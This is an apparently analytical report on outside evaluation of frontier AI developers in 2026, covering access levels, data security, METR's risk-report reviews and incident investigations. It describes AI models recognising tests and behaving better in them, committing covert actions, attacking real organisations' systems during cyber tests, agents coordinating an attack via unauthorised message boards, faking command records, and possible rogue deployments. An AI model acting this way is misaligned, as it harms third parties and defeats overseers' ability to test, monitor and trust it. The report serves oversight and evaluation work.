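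At AAL-3 the auditor drops most of that trust. The engagement lasts years, and the auditor has white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything. Records of computing power could show whether the company had hidden a large training run. AAL-4 adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections, and is meant to catch even a well-funded company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty. They guess that either level could cost several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 they considered neither feasible.

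They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The level numbers in the two papers don't correspond; for example, AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for each possible next token, which AL1 does not. The access levels are more useful for negotiating an evaluation. A reader deciding whether to trust a company will find the assurance levels more useful because they show what the auditor had to assume.

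### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that black-box tests are becoming weaker evidence about deception. Advanced models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may behave better because of it, in which case good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how they will behave in use. Evaluators who read the chain of thought can detect this when the model writes that it suspects a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing so. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to see the model's internal signals.

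Apollo cites an experiment with OpenAI's o3 as evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Some kinds of misbehaviour also increased when Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

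Anthropic's work also suggests that reading the chain of thought misses most cases in which a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos Preview wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, and in another 6.5% its internal signals suggested awareness that it didn't mention. In other work, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences and found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time.

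These results strongly support more than black-box access. Their support for white-box access is less complete, because the o3 experiment required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, and reading some activations would count as grey-box access under Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Apollo asks at minimum for access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's tools and intermediate activations. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress the model's awareness of being tested whenever the company does so in its own safety tests. The last request is hard to argue against, because outsiders can't otherwise check the company's result.

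The objections concern security, cost and the quality of the methods. Activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that evaluators can work on the company's premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights. They add that employees may be a greater risk, since rival companies regularly try to hire them. But how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for serious research is still an open problem, and Apollo accepts that researchers have yet to work out the details. Building one would also take time from security and safety staff, whom companies may prefer to use elsewhere.

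The more serious objection is that the methods are immature. Nobody knows the true rate of test awareness, so nobody can say whether 6.5% or 16% is closer, or whether both tools miss most of it. Suppressing an internal signal may also disturb the model in other ways, which could cause the extra misbehaviour. Researchers quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubt even simpler tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves outside the specific settings of a test.

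White-box methods are still immature, which is a reason to distrust an evaluator who uses them and reports finding no deception. It is a weaker reason to refuse access, because positive findings can still be useful. If a signal seems to indicate that a model is aware of being tested, the evaluator can alter it and compare the effect with that of altering an unrelated signal. The methods are also unlikely to improve quickly if only company staff can try them on the most capable models. White-box access is worth its drawbacks for claims about deception in models that recognise tests, but many simpler claims, such as whether a model refuses a given request, don't need it.

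### What a clean sample of transcripts proves

Evaluators can also look for misconduct in transcripts of a model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs that the model is being tested. If a share p of all runs contains misconduct, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts are all clean is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an evaluator reads n transcripts and finds no misconduct, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty.

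With 300 clean transcripts, the upper bound on the misconduct rate is 1%, and with 30,000 it is 0.01%. Even at 0.01%, a company whose agents complete a million runs could have 100 episodes of misconduct. That might be tolerable if the agents exaggerate their progress, but not if they break into other companies' servers.

The calculation fails if the developer picks the transcripts. If 10,000 of the million runs contain misconduct, a rate of 1%, the developer could still hand over 30,000 clean ones, and the evaluator would calculate a bound 100 times lower than the true rate. This can happen without dishonesty, because the developer may leave out runs that contain customer data or that an older system failed to log. Selection can also make the estimate too high. For example, the share of Hugging Face transcripts with faked command records is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's agents do this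 in general, because the company found the first batch by searching for signs of the intrusion. To use the 3/n rule, evaluators need a complete list of runs and must draw the sample themselves. They can check the list against records of computing power to see whether any large runs are missing.

Misconduct can also be hard to recognise. If a reader notices only one bad transcript in ten, the bound becomes ten times larger, and 30,000 apparently clean transcripts are consistent with up to 1,000 episodes in a million runs. Reading that many by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about two and a half years, which is too much work for a small team. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had much less material and still delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which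 it considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Evaluators can measure how often readers miss misconduct by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many the readers find.

The rule also assumes that the transcripts are independent, which may not be true when agents work together. Suppose the 300 transcripts come from ten groups of 30 agents, and the agents in each group share a message board and either all misbehave or all behave. The evaluator then has ten independent observations instead of 300, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. Drawing individual transcripts at random from the full list avoids this problem for past runs. The result still isn't a safe forecast, because a new tool or a change in training could cause thousands of agents to misbehave at once.

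### The access evaluators had in 2026

At the start of the year, the best access resembled AL1. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies provided their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that included pre-release checkpoints.

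Evaluators received much more outside-the-box access in the autumn. In October Anthropic gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. The restriction on architecture appears to rule out full white-box access, since inspecting a model's weights and layers reveals its architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators had narrower access.

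OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, the four could receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records. Von Arx objected that the scopes were very narrow and that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack. Of all the arrangements, METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, and none reaches AAL-3, which would let the auditor examine anything in the company.

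These agreements made several statements in the January papers outdated. Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that under the November agreement, Goodfire was to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, including during training. That is at least a white-box pilot, but its results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and it may tell the public little about whether the models are safe.

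Charnock and colleagues also found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, but OpenAI has since given two teams longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. Charnock and colleagues had also found that no company shared more about its training data than AL1 requires, but OpenAI has since agreed to give Apollo relevant training data and records of changes made during training.

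Brundage and colleagues described outside assessments as one-off snapshots that mostly examined models, not the companies behind them. METR's exercise in February and March assessed each company as a whole, and METR designed it to be repeated. But most assessments in 2026 still had a fixed end date, so the criticism remains largely correct.

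## How the data is protected while outsiders use it

The deeper access that evaluators gained in 2026 also increases the damage that a thief, a careless employee or a misbehaving model could do. Losing a model's weights would be the worst case. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how, after Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model in 2023, the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. Ordinary contractors pose a similar danger. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026).

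Secrets can also leak without anyone copying a file. An evaluator who has worked with two competing developers may remember how one of them solved a training problem and mention it to the other. If the data includes logs of ordinary use, a leak could expose customers' conversations. The tests can also harm third parties, because evaluators often run models with the safeguards off.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

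Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's Access–Risk Matrix is a table for working out which precautions each kind of access needs. They produced it for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed, some from AI developers and evaluation organisations.

Each row is something an evaluator might receive: the ability to query the model, permission to read its internals, permission to change them, its configuration, its training data, evaluation results, connected tools, or the computers it runs on. Each column is something that could go wrong. Someone could steal the model, learn enough to build a similar one, tamper with it, bypass its safeguards or use it to cause harm. Information could leak by mistake, an attacker could steal an evaluator's login, or access could continue after it should have ended.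 A cell is rated high if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access helps substantially but isn't the main route, and low if it helps only a little.

An evaluator's request for the full results of a developer's own tests on an unreleased model would fall in the row for evaluation data and results. The table gives the ratings in that row, with some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues list for each danger.

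| Danger | Rating | How the results could contribute | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Not rated | | |
| Building a similar model | Medium | They show what the model can do and how development is going | Need-to-know approval, access limited to the task |
| Tampering with the model | Low | The same reason | None listed |
| Getting round safeguards | Medium | They reveal known weaknesses and defences | Agreed disclosure procedure, time limits |
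| Use to cause harm | Low | Threat models could help an attacker choose targets | Vetting of evaluators |
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and methods could get out | Secure enclaves, security training, duty to report leaks |
| Stolen logins | Medium | An attacker could get into the evaluation systems | Hardware security keys, a security assessment before access |
| Access that outlasts the work | Not rated | | |

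For this request, the developer should focus mainly on where the evaluator will keep the files. It could let the evaluator read them only in a secure environment and agree in advance how quickly the evaluator must report a leak. If the evaluator also wants raw chains of thought, the request falls partly in the row for querying the model. That row is rated medium for theft because a rival could train on the text, so the developer should also log what the evaluator opens and prevent copying. Hurel and colleagues use the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues but put raw chains of thought at AL2 instead of AL1, so two companies could use the same label and expect different things.

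The matrix is a useful checklist, but its ratings are rough. They are based on expert opinion, published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, yet their list of controls has no entry for tampering. The ratings also don't account for how likely an attack is or what an evaluator could learn from the access, so a developer can't use them alone to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

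### Working methods and their costs

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the evaluator applies such controls. Its staff can reach most of its services only from approved devices, and METR restricts which programs its computers can run. A developer can go further and require evaluators to use a laptop it provides. This lets the developer block copying and keeps the data away from any malware on an evaluator's personal machine. However, evaluators lose their familiar analysis tools, and the developer can see which files they focus on.

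Companies can also have outsiders work in supervised rooms. The measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch embedded teams at work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An observer can stop someone from photographing a screen but can't stop them from remembering what was on it. Supervision probably does the most harm in interviews, because an engineer may say less about a failure when a colleague is listening.

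Need-to-know permissions limit how much any one person can leak. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. Staff try not to say even when METR lacks access to a model, because enough denials would reveal which one it has. New employees practise answering awkward questions.

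Because of these permissions, fewer colleagues can catch a mistake or learn from the work. After a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring, Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version (METR, 2026). METR published more detailed findings in May. The public also hears little from people who know a good deal about unreleased models, because METR asks its staff to avoid sweeping remarks outside official statements, such as that every developer is still far from building a model that can do a given task.

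An evaluator can also keep a separate team for each client, so that one developer's secrets don't reach another. Reuters reports discussion of a stricter rule that would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This could force a small nonprofit to turn down work, and it would make it harder to compare developers. Someone who has seen how two companies monitor their agents is well placed to notice what one of them lacks.

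With secure computing, evaluators send their analysis to the data instead of receiving a copy. The analysis runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects its contents even from the machine's operator, and only agreed results come out. This can protect the evaluators' test questions as well as the developer's data, but evaluators learn only what they thought to ask about. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to model weights but describe no pilot with a frontier model, so their report does not show that the method works at that scale.

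### The attacks on METR

An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. On 31 August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that it regarded as near misses. In March, attackers found an application that a METR researcher was running on a personal cloud server. A fault had disabled the application's login check, and through it they stole an access key to a developer's public models. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use models very heavily and the credits had no spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive data.

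The May incident came closer to exposing internal safety data. METR learned from a tip that hackers, possibly looking for access to frontier models, were targeting it. They probed its public systems and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials. Over the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made an unpublished database accessible. METR had meant the database to hold only data from public models, but it also held some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or reached any non-public data.

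Before these incidents, METR had earned a SOC 2 Type I certification, which assesses the design of an organisation's security controls at a single point in time. The certification did not prevent a researcher from putting a key on a personal server or sensitive data from ending up in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead, tightened its rules on outside servers and separated its public applications from its internal systems. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control in their list to the developer, but both of METR's failures were in systems the developers did not run. Developers therefore have good reason to check an evaluator's security before granting access. The incidents are a weaker reason to refuse access, since METR has no evidence that an attacker obtained internal safety data. A developer can also keep its most sensitive files on its own machines.

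### Tests that reached real systems

The matrix covers harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, but not misbehaviour by the model itself. In the summer of 2026, however, developers disclosed that models undergoing external tests had broken into real organisations' systems, in some cases as early as April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such incidents, involving six test runs in an environment operated by Irregular, the testing firm that Casar had asked about. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

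In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real but continued. In the second incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after concluding that the internet it could see was simulated. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks.

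Other Irregular clients had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also broken into a real website from Irregular's environment. It also reported separate incidents in tests by UK AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), Irregular also operated the environment involved in a disclosure by Meta. Sharing an evaluator exposed several developers to the same fault, but it may also have helped warnings pass between them. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

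Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A sample can easily miss events this rare. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after high-risk evaluations. A random sample of 1,000 from the 141,006 runs it later searched would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs involved in the incidents.

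Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts support parts of Irregular's story, so one critic was a little too harsh in telling The Record that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." But all three companies had an interest in how the incidents looked, and outsiders have no network logs to check how many scenarios were involved.

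### The stricter rules for testing partners

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. On 31 August it announced that external evaluations had resumed under new rules for every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic says it also follows the rules internally. The rules do not apply to customers using models with normal safeguards.

Several of the rules address the causes of the incidents at Irregular. Tests run without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each one. The evaluator also confirms that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another. Every prompt must identify the systems that are out of bounds in an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim that might be false. The evaluator first asks the model, under close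 supervision, to try to escape from the test environment. A monitor then watches each run and stops it if the model goes out of bounds.

These precautions would probably have prevented the incidents, since the first alone would have found the open connection. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies high-risk tests, approves internet access and sets monitoring requirements, but its announcement set no rules. Irregular promised a white paper on good practice but gave no date. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator checks whether a test environment is safe, which leaves enforcement to the developers and the evaluators they hire.

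### Whether the rules narrowed outside scrutiny

The rules made some tests less informative. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that a test without it can underestimate what a model could do for them. Anthropic allows exceptions for pre-release models but helps decide whether each exception is safe, which gives it more say over how realistic the tests of its own models are. The requirement to state the boundaries in every prompt also prevents evaluators from studying how a model behaves when the boundaries are unclear. A test with unclear boundaries revealed Opus 4.7's willingness to continue against a real target, and ordinary users often give unclear instructions. Evaluators could study this safely in a sealed environment with fake targets, but the rule makes no exception for that. The extra checks also take time, which is difficult for a firm working to a 48-hour deadline,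 and the pause left Anthropic's pre-release models without external cyber tests for up to five and a half weeks.

However, the rules cover only cyber tests with reduced safeguards. They don't restrict which transcripts evaluators may read or what they may publish, and other outside work continued. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and continued to review Anthropic's risk reports into November. These publications don't show whether cyber tests became less useful, which would require comparing results with and without internet access. The likely loss is limited to one kind of test, and it is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping models out of strangers' computers.

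Confidentiality rules may restrict scrutiny more than the rules for cyber tests do. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Whichever account is right, evaluators rely on employees to tell them what the files leave out, and employees who fear dismissal will tell them less.

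## Outside reviews of risk reports and incidents

A review of a risk report starts from a document the company itself wrote, which is one reason evaluators need employees to tell them what the files leave out. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk every time, but often thought the argument for it was weaker than Anthropic did. For one review METR had a single document, and for another it had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews.

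### How a review works

The developer first writes its case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 causing a catastrophe by sabotaging work. They considered nine ways this could happen, including the model poisoning the training data of its successors or running inside the company without permission. They also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

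The evaluator then reads the full document. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that a small METR team received redacted and unredacted versions of the draft on 20 August 2025. Anthropic also supplied a critique by one of its teams, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint.

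Next, the evaluator asks the developer questions. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that it expected its review to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and that nobody had seen it fail a test on purpose. METR also asked Anthropic to show the answers to its employees, which would let them object if they knew an answer was wrong.

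The questions uncovered a mistake that someone who read only the report couldn't have caught. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and then its reasoning will look innocent whether or not it is. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found on rechecking that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

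METR wanted to check Anthropic's written answers against interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, since one employee knows only part of how a company trained a model. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

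METR then wrote its judgement, and both documents went through several drafts. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 would need to reason in writing about any complicated plan, and that monitors would see this reasoning. METR replied that the model could have learned simpler bad habits that needed no written reasoning, such as recognising a test and behaving well in it. METR considered serious hidden misbehaviour of this kind unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

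Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which mostly concerned how it filtered data and trained its models. METR found them reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise the withheld evidence about how its models' abilities differed, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. Their confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR published the review on 28 October, ten weeks after receiving the draft.

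### The reviews of March and May 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. METR published both reviews and told readers to refer to its review of the February version, which was the report as METR had originally received it. This was an improvement on 2025, when METR published a full review only of a text that had already been revised several times.

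METR again had the unredacted report and other internal materials. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests and behaved better in them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could well have missed more. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

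An incident that Anthropic discovered later makes this last point less reassuring. In January an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's machine during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. This doesn't refute METR, because the incident involved an unfinished model running without the public version's safeguards. But a lack of known incidents is good evidence only if someone has looked hard for them. METR's 2025 review had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

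METR's most critical review, in May, covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. That section relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk was very low. METR objected to the survey's vague answer options, small sample and framing of questions, and pointed out that its own earlier research had found that people often give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted the one missing answer as a no.

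Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic asked whether the model could replace a researcher, but a model can greatly speed up research while still needing people for part of the work. Suppose a model does nine tenths of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research would then go nearly ten times faster, yet every employee could truthfully say the model can't replace a researcher. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked this kind of acceleration, which could also contribute to a catastrophe.

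METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the report. METR's own tests and the public's experience with the model had made up for the weak evidence. A company doesn't have that public experience when it is deciding whether to release a model, and never gets it for a model kept internal, such as Anthropic's "Model 2". In those cases the company's own evidence has to be good enough, and METR had found that Anthropic's evidence in February was not.

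Anthropic then revised the section, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the survey, where the problem had been one miscounted answer, but it still judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, as well as other measures that would give earlier warning of progress.

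Anthropic's next report, in August, addressed partial acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. The company also changed its threshold for automated AI research. METR's criticism may have prompted these changes, although Anthropic had its own reasons to measure the acceleration, which was becoming hard to ignore.

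### Two reviews of the August report

According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, though its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating.

METR reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they affirmed that the risk was low but questioned Anthropic's methodology. In the section, Anthropic still used its alignment tests as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, but now listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often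 than it believed. METR had raised this problem in both of its earlier sabotage reviews.

Reviewers who have only the report can check its reasoning but not its facts. A review like this one would probably have missed the 2025 error about the chain of thought, because Anthropic found it only when METR asked for more detail.

Anthropic gave one of its own models wider access than these reviewers had. The Next Web reports that an instance of Mythos 5 was given access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to write its own review of the report. Mythos 5 was one of the main models whose risk the report assessed, so its review can't replace an independent one. But Anthropic could evidently give a reviewer this much material, at least when the reviewer was a model running on its own systems.

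Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of the October review or to stop METR from publishing it. It did neither, and the review's conclusions did not change during the company's checks.

METR had far more information for its review of the automated research section. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR analysed internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. METR also read the private version of the risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

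METR's main disagreement was that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's companion study of research speed, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

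The verdicts on risk and on the threshold are compatible. A model should reach an early warning threshold before it becomes seriously dangerous, so that the company has time to strengthen its protections. A company that judges its models to be below the threshold when they have already crossed it loses some of that time, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

METR's two reviews did not cover the report's material on biological and chemical weapons, which requires different expertise. SecureBio, which specialises in evaluating biological risks, has carried out a pilot review. Anthropic's safety policy did not guarantee any of these reviews. In it, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside reviews, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

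### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed risks itself instead of reviewing a company's assessment. It looked at the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that combined the approved facts with its own tests and published sources. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which gave METR more independence than it had in earlier evaluations.

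METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against shutdown attempts. It expected the danger to grow in the following months.

Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. It could therefore read an unflattering private report, withdraw, and not appear in the public report.

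This could mislead readers. Suppose 100 companies join and METR finds serious problems at 30 of them. If 15 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70 then leave, the public report covers 78 companies, 15 of which have serious problems. Readers would put the share at 19% instead of 30%, and couldn't correct the estimate without knowing how many companies had left. In METR's pilot, the public knows of four participants but can't tell whether a fifth withdrew.

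A company with something embarrassing to hide has more reason to leave, so silent exits make reassuring findings less trustworthy. They don't weaken METR's warning about rogue deployments in the same way, because METR based that warning on the companies that stayed.

The option to leave can affect a report even when no company uses it, because an evaluator has a reason to keep the companies involved. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships influenced how it designed the pilot and which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions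 despite these compromises.

There is a good argument for allowing silent exits in the pilot, because no company knew how the process would turn out and some might have refused to join if they couldn't leave quietly. The argument is weaker for a second round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026. Readers would notice if one of the four original companies was missing, but they couldn't tell whether it had left after seeing its results or hadn't joined that round. METR could remove most of the bias from silent exits by naming the participants at the start.

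### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An incident investigation has a narrower task than a risk review. It aims to find out what happened and why. On 28 July 2026, while OpenAI was still dealing with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. The proposal sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need, and how investigators should share their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes this access as examining transcripts, interviewing employees, and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

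METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the attack on 26 August, just over five weeks after OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Working from transcripts, a copy of the agents' message board and interviews with OpenAI staff, they reported that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the test's scoring system worked, and less in stealing the answers.

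The investigators had much of what METR had proposed in July. The largest gap was in the evidence about training, so they couldn't show whether training had rewarded such behaviour. They also had few transcripts from May and June, when, according to employees, models were already setting up unauthorised message boards.

OpenAI chose the transcripts, so the investigators couldn't estimate how often such behaviour happened across the company. They also couldn't assume that every logged action had taken place, because the agents had faked some of their command records. Their finding about motive is less certain than their finding that the agents cooperated, since the messages are direct evidence only of cooperation.

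According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found in its own tests that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than 100 times when they ran with the setup used for ChatGPT. Users can't judge the remaining risk without knowing the starting rate. If agents had misbehaved in one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, far too many for a product with millions of users, whereas a starting rate of one in 100,000 would fall to one in ten million. An outsider could check the claim by running the same agents many times with both setups and counting the attacks.

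### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR has also been investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations from Irregular's test environment. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review, and the two had signed an agreement by 9 September. The agreement covers four incidents, one more than Anthropic had disclosed in July, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

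A request from METR led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident before METR had published anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its July search of about 141,000 test runs had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the transcripts of those runs in August while collecting material to share with METR, and a scan of them turned up the January attack by the early version of Opus 4.6.

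SC Media reports that in the January incident, the model accidentally made its task impossible by giving its target a duplicate network address. It tried to quit eight times but couldn't. It then found a real organisation's machine, took a password from a file, gained administrator access and viewed one person's personal information. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it described the machine as a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21%. These answers are weak evidence of what the model believed in January, because it may have made up an explanation afterwards.

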